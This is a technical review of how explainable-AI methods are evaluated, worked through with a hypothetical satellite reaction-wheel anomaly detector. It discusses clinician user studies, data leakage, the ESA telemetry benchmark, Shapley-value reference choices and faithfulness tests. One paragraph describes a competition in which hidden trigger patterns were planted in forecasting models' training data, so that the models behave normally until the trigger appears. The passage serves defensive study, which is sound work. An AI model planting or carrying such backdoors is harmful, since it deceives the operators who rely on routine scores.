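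Self-reported understanding can also be unreliable. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists assessed six kinds of explanation and often misjudged how well they understood them.

An experiment can miss over-reliance if the AI is never wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot in which all the diagnostic advice was correct, and acknowledges this as a limitation. In the alarm example, a test restricted to the 80 right alarms would show correct decisions rising from 72 to 78 but would miss the damage on the wrong alarms.

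### How often researchers test explanations with people

Suh and colleagues report the lowest estimate, 0.7% (128 of 18,254 papers), but the figure depends heavily on how they searched. They first collected papers with a phrase such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. To find tests with people, they kept papers in which "human" or "user" came shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list does not include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with twelve pilots" would not count. Neither would one that said "twelve pilots evaluated the explanations", because it lacks "human" or "user".

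The team discarded 16 of the resulting papers as off topic and found that 54% of the other 237 had tested their explanations on people. The rest had the right words in their abstracts but no such tests. Some had instead compared their explanations with labels that people had provided earlier.

The 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found at machine-learning conferences is about sixteen times the 0.7% found in the larger collection. Their survey did not depend on how an abstract described its tests, and it counted only papers whose main subject was explainability. The larger collection covers a decade and all fields, so it probably includes many papers that apply a standard explainer to a scientific dataset without proposing anything new for users. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier review of about 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five involved users. It seems best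 to treat 0.7% as a lower bound, and none of these figures is an estimate for spaceflight.

Even when researchers involve people, the test may not fit the task. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) screened titles and abstracts for user studies, then checked 274 healthcare papers in full. They excluded 84 that had no user study, 39 that did not evaluate the explanation, 19 that left out details the review needed, and 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical background judging breast cancer predictions. After some smaller exclusions, 82 papers remained.

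Like the participants, the questions can be unsuitable. Suh and colleagues found many papers that simply asked people whether a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. A high score on either question is little evidence of how the method affects people's decisions.

### Experiments with clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of whether explanations protect people from a wrong model. The study ran from April 2022 to January 2023, so its AI models are old, but few later experiments are as large. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia,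 heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes in each case.

The clinicians first saw two cases without AI, and their accuracy on these was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

| AI model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
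|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the standard model, most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the heatmaps added about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence intervals for the gains without and with heatmaps (0.5 to 5.2 and 2.0 to 6.9) overlap so much that the heatmaps may have added nothing. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have helped, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not make up for a loss of 11.3 points.

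Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps contained a warning, because they highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. To use this warning, a clinician had to recognise what the heatmap was highlighting, realise that it had nothing to do with pneumonia, and discount the prediction. An operator who sees a temperature channel at the top of the wheel chart would have to reason in much the same way, probably in less time.

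A smaller experiment shows the value of testing the prediction and the explanation separately. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times in succession. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap added to the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. Yet in their summary of effects on decisions, Ud Din and colleagues list the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results for explanations, although the prediction accounts for 5.2 of those 6 points. Xu and colleagues warn about the same error of attribution in planning, and it may inflate the review's count of 23 positive results among 34 studies of decision-making.

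*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, February 2026) describes a similar three-step test for insulin doses. Eight clinicians recommended doses for 40 hospital patients, first without AI, then with a dose suggested by the AI, and finally with both that dose and a list of the factors behind it. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those chosen by a panel of three specialists.

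| Condition | Average dose error, in units of insulin | Average confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The total reduction in error was significant, but the change in error between the AI dose and the explanation was not. Clinicians with one to three years of experience improved significantly. The more experienced group also became more confident, but their accuracy barely changed, so their confidence ratings would have been a poor guide to the quality of their decisions.

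The design probably makes the explanation look slightly more helpful than it was. Every clinician went through the conditions in the same order with the same patients, so practice or memory could account for part of the improvement. The researchers left at least a week between conditions and did not tell participants that the cases were repeats, which would reduce this effect but not remove it.

He and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong explanations. In ten cases they shuffled the factors and their contributions so that the explanations contradicted medical knowledge, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the AI system shrank and in places reversed, and junior clinicians were affected most. The benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, so it isn't clear how much of the decline came from worse doses. Jabbour and colleagues tested a faulty model whose heatmaps gave a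 clue to the fault, whereas in this test the explanation was wrong regardless of the quality of the suggested dose. A safety-critical system could fail in either way, and passing one test does not imply passing the other.

### Where explanations have helped

Some experiments found clear benefits. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, diagnostic accuracy rose significantly, from 78.8% to 80.9%, with example-based explanations. Heatmaps and similar attributions had a less certain effect on decisions.

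In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), the closest case to spacecraft operations, 45 people recruited online tried to work out how to help a robot recover when it could not complete its plan. Some received no explanation, some received an explanation of the failed action, and some received one that also described the robot's surroundings. Those told about the surroundings proposed significantly more accurate solutions than those told only about the failed action. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence, so higher confidence again did not indicate which was more useful. The participants were not trained operators, who might already know the context.

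Explanations can also help when the AI is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports that when people without medical training and the AI had both misjudged a radiology report, the AI's explanation for its wrong answer moved people towards the right one. A plausible reading of these results is that explanations help most when they supply something the user lacks, such as context or experience, and least when the user must notice a flaw in the model unaided. There are too few comparable experiments to be confident of this.

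### A test for the wheel chart

A simulator experiment could borrow the better features of these studies. Operators trained on the satellite or a similar one would be randomly assigned to work with or without the chart. Both groups would have the alarm, the telemetry and ten minutes per case. Some alarms would be wrong, and in some of those the detector would depend on an irrelevant channel, which a faithful chart would give operators a chance to notice. The experimenters would record each decision and how long it took, and would decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error before they saw the results.

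They should also report acceptance of right and wrong alarms separately, because a simulator may need more wrong alarms than the mission would produce. If p is the share of alarms that are right, and operators accept a share a of right alarms and b of wrong ones, then:

share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

In the invented alarm example, 80% of alarms are right (p = 0.8) and the explanations slightly reduce accuracy. If 95% of alarms were right and operators accepted the same shares of right and wrong alarms as before, accuracy would be 88.5% without explanations and 93.9% with them. The explanations would start to improve accuracy once about 82% of alarms were right. This is only a first estimate, because operators might well change their habits with a better detector, but readers can't make it without separate acceptance rates for right and wrong alarms.

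The hardest part may be finding enough operators. A simple comparison needs about 490 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 84% to 90% correct decisions at the usual 5% significance level. With four operators per group, each would have to handle more than 120 alarms. The actual number would be higher because repeated decisions by one person are not independent. A small mission team could instead ask each operator for a decision before and after seeing the chart, and report which decisions changed and why. This would give some evidence for the third stage, a changed decision, but would not establish the size of any benefit.

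## Data provenance and the predictor

If operators decide no better with the wheel chart than without it, the chart may be at fault, but the detector may also have learned the wrong pattern, or the team may have trained it on unsuitable data. Readers can tell these cases apart if the study describes its data and its predictor.

### Faults that an explanation inherits

A faithful explanation describes whatever the predictor learned, including its mistakes. Suppose the team trained the wheel detector on telemetry from months when the satellite stayed in sunlight. When the satellite later passes through the Earth's shadow, the wheel bearings cool and the network reconstructs the unfamiliar temperatures badly. The detector raises an alarm, and the chart correctly ranks bearing temperature first. An operator could easily take this for a thermal fault, because the chart doesn't show that the training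 data contained no eclipses. The paper can disclose this gap in one sentence by stating the period the data covers.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a real case in which his group trained neural networks on photographs of faces where wearing a necktie was closely linked to gender. The networks consistently misclassified people in neckties as not smiling. Heatmaps helped the group find this bias, and most of the correction methods they tried then reduced it. Because the heatmaps were faithful to the networks, they were useful to researchers looking for an artefact, but they would have misled anyone using them to learn how to recognise a smile.

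A faithfulness test would not catch either error, because both explanations match their predictors. Comparing groups of cases works better. For example, the wheel team could run the detector on healthy windows from inside and outside the Earth's shadow and compare the alarm rates, but only if somebody recorded which windows were in shadow.

### What to report about the data

The entries for the wheel are invented.

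| Report | Wheel example | Claim that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One mission, four wheels of one design | The result applies to other satellites |
| Period | Two years, including four eclipse seasons | The detector copes with changing conditions |
| Sensors | Sixteen channels, one reading a second | Each bar stands for a quantity that engineers can check |
| Real or simulated | Real telemetry with simulated faults added | The detector finds faults as they occur in orbit |
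| Labels | Two engineers marked each fault, using incident reports | The answers used for scoring are right |
| Exclusions | Commanded manoeuvres and six days of missing data | The false-alarm rate holds in daily operation |
| Event rate | Three real faults in two years | Most alarms will be right |
| Split | First year for training, second for testing | The detector works on faults it has not seen |

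If any data are simulated, authors also need to show how far the simulator can be trusted, and this evidence belongs under the validation setting.

The event rate is easy to overlook because researchers often test on a convenient mixture of normal and faulty windows. Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, cite a study of seven spacecraft over a decade that found fewer than 200 critical anomalies, or fewer than three per spacecraft per year. If the wheel detector checks one window a minute and raises a false alarm on one normal window in a thousand, it will raise about 526 false alarms a year. Even if it catches every critical anomaly, fewer than 1% of its alarms will be right. Catching less serious faults and merging neighbouring alarms would both raise this share, but it would probably stay far below the 80%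 in the earlier example of 100 alarms.

### Leakage

Leakage happens when information from the test data reaches the predictor during training. The test score then overstates how well the predictor will do on new data.

Splitting time series at random can easily leak information from the training set into the test set. For example, a team might have ten thousand telemetry windows from 25 anomalies, 400 from each, and train a classifier to tell them from normal windows. If the team picks a fifth of the windows at random for testing, each anomaly has on average 320 windows in the training set and 80 in the test set. Neighbouring windows overlap or lie seconds apart, so almost every test window has a near-copy in the training set. The classifier can score well by recognising these near-copies, so the score is a poor guide to how it would handle a new anomaly. The explanations may also look better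 than they should, because an engineer who reviews charts from the test set is mostly reviewing anomalies that the classifier was trained on.

The autoencoder described earlier learns only from normal windows, but a random split would still overstate its performance. Its normal test windows would lie next to normal training windows, so it would reconstruct them unusually well and raise few false alarms.

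To avoid this, researchers should keep all the data from each anomaly on one side of the split and test on a later period than they train on. Splitting by anomaly isn't enough, because if the training set includes anomalies from after the test period, the predictor has already been trained on data showing how the wheel ages.

Leakage can also happen in less obvious ways. A team may calculate a channel's average from the whole dataset before splitting it, choose the alarm threshold after seeing the test scores, or fill a gap in the data with a later reading. Readers can spot these only if the paper gives the steps in order. Authors can check for the main problem by repeating the test with whole anomalies held out. A large fall in the score suggests leakage, although the held-out anomalies might just be harder.

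### Why the number of windows misleads

Suppose the team now holds out five whole anomalies, trains the classifier on the other twenty, and finds that it detects all five. The paper could truthfully report that the test set contained 2,000 anomalous windows, but the team has only five observations for estimating what share of future anomalies the classifier will detect.

An exact two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its lower limit is the detection rate p at which five successes out of five would happen only 2.5% of the time:

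p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48

The result is therefore compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48%, at which the classifier would miss about half of future anomalies. If it had detected four of the five, the lower limit would be 28%.

If the classifier flags all 2,000 windows and the team treats them as independent, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/2000), or 99.8%. This is wrong because 400 windows from one anomaly mostly repeat the same information. The team could double the number of windows by starting a new one twice as often, without observing any more anomalies.

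Even the 48% assumes that the five anomalies resemble a random sample of future ones. If all five were worn bearings, the team can learn little from them about electrical faults.

To put the lower limit at 90%, the team would have to detect 36 out of 36 held-out anomalies, but it has only 25. It could test on all 25 by holding out each group of five in turn and training a new classifier each time. With no misses, the formula would give a lower limit of 86%. But this would describe five different classifiers, most of them trained on data from after their test period.

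The same counting applies to explanations. A paper might report that the explainer ranked the correct channel first in 95% of 2,000 charts, but if those charts come from five anomalies, the study tested the explainer on only five faults.

### ESA's telemetry benchmark

*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (ESA-ADB) shows what good documentation looks like and which problems it leaves unsolved. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) published real telemetry from three ESA missions but left the third mission out of the benchmark because its anomalies were few and trivial and its data had many gaps.

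| | Mission1 | Mission2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 76, of which 58 monitored for anomalies | 100, of which 47 monitored |
| Length (anonymised) | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare nominal events | 78 | 613 |
| Training data | First 84 months | First 21 months |

Rare nominal events are unusual but expected changes, such as commanded manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. Whether a change is nominal can depend on context. For example, a reset is an anomaly unless operators commanded it.

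ESA's incident reports gave only approximate times and a small fraction of the affected channels, and often omitted well-known anomalies, so operations engineers and machine-learning specialists labelled the telemetry by hand, channel by channel. The machine-learning specialists then used detection algorithms to look for missed events. This probably improved the labels, but it may have favoured the kinds of anomaly that algorithms find easily. Kotowski and colleagues accept that some labels are wrong, and they consider the end times of anomalies less reliable than the start times. They also chose missions with anomalies that were hard to detect with simple limit checks, so the data don't represent ESA's fleet as a whole.

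Each mission is split in time order, with the first half used for training and the second for testing. The last three months of the training half are used for validation, which means checking the model during development. The team also had to change the software it built on, which by default let some algorithms learn from the whole dataset, including the part used for scoring. Information from later data still enters in two ways. If a channel has no reading at the start of a series, the gap is filled with its first later reading. And when recommending which telecommands (instructions sent to the satellite) to use as inputs, the team left out some that never occur in the test data. The paper describes both issues, and neither is likely to matter much.

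Anonymisation is the most serious limit for research on explanations. ESA withheld the names of the channels and the quantities they measure, so outside researchers can't tell whether it makes engineering sense for channel 44 to top a chart, or check the chart against the laws of physics. They can compare the chart with the channels that annotators marked as affected. This tests whether the explanation is right about the satellite, but not its faithfulness, because a fault can affect a channel that didn't influence the detector.

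The benchmark's scores also need careful reading. Its main score combines precision P, the share of detections that are real events, with recall R, the share of events that the algorithm finds:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

This gives precision more weight, because false alarms waste operators' time and discourage them from using a detector. A correction lowers precision if the algorithm flags a lot of normal time. Without this correction, an algorithm that raised one continuous alarm for the whole mission would have perfect precision.

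On six channels of Mission1, the best algorithm was a modified version of Telemanom, a neural network that forecasts each channel and flags large errors. It scored 0.786, with a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.424, so it missed more than half of the events. On all of the mission's channels it scored 0.061. When the team counted only anomalies, not rare nominal events, it reached 0.968. A score on this benchmark therefore means little unless the authors name the mission, the channels and the kinds of event counted. On Mission2, no algorithm accurately identified the nine anomalies among the many nominal events. Even if an algorithm found all nine, the lower limit on its detection rate would be only 66% by the calculation used for the five held-out anomalies.

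### What to report about the predictor

A description of the predictor should cover:

- version: the exact model that produced the explained outputs, including any later compression;
- training date, and the data used in the latest round of training;
- inputs: every channel and command that the model received, and how the authors processed them;
- performance on the cases that the paper explains, as well as overall;
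- calibration: whether the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right;
- a simple baseline, tested on the same data;
- a readable model, tested on the same data, or a reason for not trying one.

The version matters because teams often change a model between the experiment and its use. Goetze and colleagues built a forecasting model that scored 92.7% on ESA-ADB's main measure, then shrank it to fit on a small satellite, which lowered the score to 88.8%. The loss is modest, but the smaller model may compute its predictions differently. If a team made its charts with the large model and flew the small one, the charts would describe a different model from the one on board.

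Performance on the explained cases matters because authors choose their examples. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 207 papers that applied explainable AI to satellite and aerial sensing, and found that over 90% of authors offered only anecdotal evidence for their explanations. Authors should at least report how they picked their examples and whether the predictor was right in each case. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, since a detector can be right about nearly all normal windows and wrong about most of its alarms.

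A model is calibrated if events it gives a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Suppose a version of the wheel detector displays "90% probability of a fault", but only 60% of such alarms are correct. A chart that divides the 90% among sixteen channels may be perfectly faithful to the model, but it explains a number that is 30 points too high. The autoencoder's anomaly score is not a probability, so its authors should report how often alarms at different score levels were correct.

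A simple baseline can remove the need for a separate explainer. On the full set of Mission2 channels, the best algorithm in ESA-ADB was a rule that flags any reading more than five standard deviations from the channel's average in normal training data. It scored 0.241, and the best neural network scored 0.071. The rule's flags need no further explanation, because each one means that a particular channel was too far from its usual value. But 0.241 is still a poor score, and on the full set of Mission1 channels the same rule scored only 0.003, against 0.061 for the best neural network. Kotowski and colleagues also warn that the rule can't detect readings that are abnormal only in their context, and consider it usually a bad choice in practice. Researchers therefore have to justify a readable model separately for each mission. If a paper tests no baseline, readers can't judge whether the complex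 model performs well enough to justify the work of explaining it.

### Claims that go beyond the model tested

Authors may test one version of one model and then draw conclusions about AI in general. In *Frontier Lag* (posted May 2026, revised September), Gringras and Salahshoor audited research on language models to measure how common this is. They searched 112,303 papers and used a language model to select 18,574 that tested named language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For each paper whose model had a rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time.

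The model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best available, which is roughly 30% more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet the conclusions in an estimated 52.5% of abstracts were about "AI" as a category.

It seems safe to conclude that most papers test models behind the frontier, but the size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. For the other papers, the audit generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a rated model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Authors who record the date may take more care to test a recent model, so this figure may not apply to the other papers.

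Some language models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, but only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning-capable models stated which setting they used. The audit recorded GPT-3.5 or an older model as the strongest model in 185 of 3,868 papers from 2026. Only 33 of these papers named such a model. Most of the others wrote only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5, so some of them may have tested a much newer model.

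Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any experiments, and they point out that a newer model might have given the same results. They also found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones.

A paper on satellites can overgeneralize in the same way, although these figures don't apply to telemetry detectors and a mission may have good reasons to fly an old model that engineers know well. A team that tested one autoencoder, trained once on data from one satellite, can report that this version's charts identified the faulty wheel in, say, four of five simulated faults, but it can't conclude that explainable AI identifies faults in satellites.

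### How explanations go stale

Naming the version helps only until somebody retrains the model. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*, note that teams must regularly retrain or fine-tune telemetry models because the space environment and mission phase change. Each round can also let in bad data. For an ESA competition, they inserted hidden patterns into the training data of 45 forecasting models and asked entrants to reconstruct them. Such a model behaves much like a clean one until the pattern appears in its input, so routine performance scores are unlikely to expose it. A harmless new sequence of commands can leave a similar trace. For both reasons, a report on a retrained model should include the source of the new data as well as the model's scores.

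In his paper on evolving data, written for a workshop on explainable AI in space, Stefanowski argues that most explanation methods assume a fixed model and fixed data. When either changes, explanations can become outdated, inconsistent or misleading. Concept drift is a change in the process that generates the data.

The wheel detector could have both problems. As a wheel ages, its friction may rise until a healthy wheel needs 8% more current than it did at launch. If the team does not retrain the detector, a counterfactual such as "with 10% less current there would have been no alarm" may describe a state that no healthy wheel of this age can reach. If the team retrains the detector on recent telemetry, the same window may no longer cause an alarm. A chart saved before the retraining still describes the old detector correctly, but it will mislead an operator who uses it as a guide to the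 new one. General statements, such as "motor current drives most alarms" in a training manual, are especially likely to stay in use after the model they describe has been replaced.

Researchers have started to use explanations to track drift as well. Stefanowski describes two approaches from his own group. The first represents a model's behaviour by prototypes, which are typical examples, and measures how far these move between one period and the next. In experiments on synthetic and real data streams, such measures helped to detect drift. The second uses group counterfactuals, which give one shared change that would alter the prediction for a whole group of similar cases. If u is the change for a group before the drift and v the change afterwards, their cosine similarity measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

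cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose a group of wheel alarms once needed one unit less current, u = (−1, 0), and now needs 0.6 units less current and 0.8 units less temperature, v = (−0.6, −0.8). The similarity between u and v is 0.6, which suggests that temperature has started to matter. The similarity does not depend on the size of the change, so it would be 1 if the group now needed two units less current instead of one. The method also tracks where the groups lie, which can reveal some changes that the similarity misses.

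A mission team could make a simpler check by keeping a fixed set of reference windows, recomputing their charts after every retraining, and reporting how many have a different top channel. A change means that what operators learned from the old charts may no longer hold, though it is not necessarily a fault, since the new model may be right to rely on other channels. The team would have to work out from its own telemetry how often to repeat the check between retrainings, because Stefanowski's paper is an overview and does not measure how quickly explanations become outdated.

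## The explainer and tests of its faithfulness

A team that freezes its detector and documents its data can still get two different charts for the same window, because the explainer has its own settings. Readers need these settings to reproduce a chart. They also need separate evidence that the chart matches the detector, because the settings don't show this.

### What to report about the explainer

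Suppose the wheel team stops charting the reconstruction error and uses SHAP to divide the anomaly score among the sixteen channels. The entries in this table are invented.

| Report | Wheel example | What readers cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any predictor | What the bars measure |
| Software version | Release number of the explainer library | Whether another release would give the same bars |
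| Parameters | 1,024 combinations of channels per chart | How rough the estimate is |
| Reference data | 100 healthy windows at similar wheel speeds | What the explainer compares the window with |
| Random seeds | Five seeds, with results for each | Whether a second run would agree |
| Output explained | Anomaly score, before the threshold | Which number the bars divide |
| Features and display | One signed bar per channel | Whether the authors merged or rescaled any bars |
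| Displayed cases | First ten alarms of the test year | Whether the authors picked the best-looking charts |

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist that covers most of these entries as well as test results. It has no item for how authors chose the cases they display, which is unfortunate because fixing a selection rule in advance takes little effort.

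The way features are defined can affect an explanation, which is easy to overlook. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives cases where replacing exact ages with age bands lowered the rank of age in an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) made a similar change while keeping the prediction model fixed. In all six conditions, the size of SHAP's contribution for age changed by more than the explainer's sampling noise, but the ranking of the features barely changed. The wheel team should therefore state whether each bar stands for one channel or all four channels of a wheel.

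Software can record much of this automatically. *SWXAI* (Mervyn, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for research on space weather, the solar activity that can disrupt satellites. The library saves every explanation with its settings and figures. In three examples, its output exactly matched that of the underlying explainers, so it added no errors of its own. These comparisons did not test whether those explainers are faithful to the predictors, and the paper leaves checks by domain experts to future work.

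### Shapley values and the reference

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the predictor's average output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and all others take values from the reference data. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

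φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The right-hand bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The left-hand bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when features join in random order. A feature's Shapley value is thus the average change in output when it joins.

For a linear model, the change is the same whichever features have already joined. If the inputs are independent, wᵢ is the weight of feature i and μᵢ is its mean in the reference data, then:

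φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

A hypothetical detector takes two inputs, bearing temperature T in degrees and motor current I in amps, and computes the score f = 0.5T + 2I. A window with T = 30 and I = 4 scores 23. The team might compare this window with one from a busy wheel in the Earth's shadow or one from a lightly loaded wheel in sunlight.

| Reference | Score at the reference | Contribution of temperature | Contribution of current |
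|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow: T = 20, I = 3.5 | 17 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Sunlight: T = 29, I = 2 | 18.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The ranking reverses although the detector, the window and the score stay the same. Both charts are correct, because the wheel is much warmer than a busy wheel in shadow and draws much more current than a lightly loaded one in sunlight. An operator who sees only the bars can't tell which comparison the team made.

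The choice of reference data doesn't always matter this much. *RelShap* (2026) argues that different reference datasets give nearly the same result as long as their distributions match the data that the model learned from. Satellite telemetry can easily break that condition, for instance if the reference windows contain no eclipses. One remedy is to choose reference data that resemble the anomaly, as *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) does for electricity use. The wheel team would have to choose carefully which quantities to match. Matching on wheel speed and sunlight makes the comparison fairer, but matching on motor current would give the reference the same high current and shrink the motor-current bar, which the operator needs.

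Shapley values are also ambiguous when inputs are correlated. The definition of v(S) above mixes actual and reference values freely, so the detector may have to score physically impossible combinations. An alternative is to fill in the missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. Suppose the detector ignores temperature, with f = 2I, but temperature and current always rise together. If the current is 4 and its reference mean is 2, free mixing gives current a contribution of 4 and temperature 0. The alternative gives each of them 2, because the current can be inferred from the temperature. Free mixing is better here for an operator who wants to know what the detector used. Sarpong and Commey consider a Shapley value underdetermined unless the authors state which definition they used.

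### Running the explainer twice

An exact calculation for sixteen channels has to evaluate 2¹⁶ (65,536) sets of channels. If the explainer averages each set over 100 reference windows, it runs the detector about 6.6 million times for one chart. Most explainers avoid this by sampling, so the chart depends partly on chance.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP's explanations change when it is run repeatedly on the same model and input. In their opening example, a model confidently refuses a loan. The top three reasons in one run were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, they were savings, the current account and credit history. The researchers tested four datasets, with five runs and 100 reference rows per run. They found that such disagreement was widespread and also occurred when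 the model was confident.

One of the sampling strategies Hwang and colleagues tried condenses the reference data into a few typical rows. This made the runs more alike, but it also slightly changed what the explainer measured and could move the charts well away from those based on the full training data. They could not control every source of randomness inside the explainer, so they do not attribute all of the variation to the choice of reference rows.

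The wheel team should regenerate each displayed chart with several seeds and report how often the top channel stays the same. If it often changes, a larger sample may help but would take more computation.

### Test 1: randomising the parameters

An explanation of a trained detector should change if somebody destroys what the detector has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

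1. Compute explanations for a set of inputs with the trained predictor.
2. Replace its learned weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer from the output backwards.
3. Compute the explanations again for the same inputs.
4. Measure how similar each pair is, for example by the correlation between their rankings.

The test checks whether the explanation depends on the learned weights at all. Adebayo and colleagues applied it to heatmap methods for image classifiers. Simple gradients passed, but a popular method called guided backpropagation produced nearly the same heatmaps no matter how many layers they randomised. Its output also resembled that of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any model. Such heatmaps look convincing because people expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline.

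The test result can depend on the similarity measure. For a method called integrated gradients, the heatmaps of the randomised network still looked like the bird, and the rankings stayed similar when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

Passing a sanity check that randomizes the model's weights is weak evidence that an explainer is faithful, since an explainer that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. Failing the check can also be misleading. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changed the task to control for confounding factors, and guided backpropagation then passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model.

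The original wheel chart, which shows each channel's reconstruction error, could fail in this way. An untrained autoencoder may output values close to zero for every channel. If the team has scaled the channels to average zero, each channel's error is then roughly the square of its distance from average, so an extreme motor current tops the chart with or without training. The chart would still exactly break down the trained detector's score, but the team would have learned that, for this fault, the chart shows little more than which channel is furthest from its average.

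Authors should report the rank correlation between attributions before and after randomisation, with and without their signs, averaged over many windows and several sets of random weights. Sarpong and Commey's table of published results has no entry for KernelSHAP or LIME, so anyone using these on telemetry will probably have to run the test themselves.

### Test 2: deleting and inserting inputs

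The deletion test, the worked example in the XAI Evaluation Card, removes the top-ranked features first, which should make the output fall quickly. The insertion test starts from the reference and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Both tests check whether the top-ranked features have the largest effect on the output.

The two-input detector shows how much the result depends on the replacement values.

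| Replacement values | Score as temperature, then current, is replaced | Score as current, then temperature, is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow: T = 20, I = 3.5 | 23 → 18 → 17 | 23 → 22 → 17 |
| Sunlight: T = 29, I = 2 | 23 → 22.5 → 18.5 | 23 → 19 → 18.5 |

With the shadow values, the score falls faster if temperature is removed first, so the chart with temperature on top does better on the test. With the sunlight values, the chart with current on top does better. Each chart does better when the test uses the same reference values that produced the chart. A good deletion score may therefore show only that the authors used the same reference values for the explanation and the test.

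Correlated channels can also make removal tests misleading. Gipiškis and Kurasova note that a model may use a remaining redundant feature instead. If two sensors measure the same bearing, removing one may hardly change the score, even though its first-place ranking in the chart was correct.

One way to avoid unnatural inputs is to remove the top features from the training data, train a new model and see whether its accuracy falls further than after removing random features. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it needs a new model for every comparison. It also measures how informative the features are to a new model, which may differ from how the original detector used them.

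For the wheel, replacing channel values with readings from healthy windows at a similar speed is safer than setting them to zero. Authors should state the replacement values and report the area under the deletion curve minus the average area for random deletion orders. A more negative difference is better. They should repeat the test with a second set of replacement values and say so if a different explainer scores best.

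### Test 3: small perturbations

To test stability, the team adds a little noise to a window, checks that the anomaly score has hardly changed, and computes the chart again. A common measure is the largest change in the explanation φ for any input y within a distance r of the original input x:

maximum of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ for all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The radius r should match the sensors' actual noise. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks on image classifiers in which a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the image barely affects the prediction but greatly alters the heatmap. Random noise rarely produces such changes, so a test that uses it can't guarantee that the heatmap will stay stable under attack.

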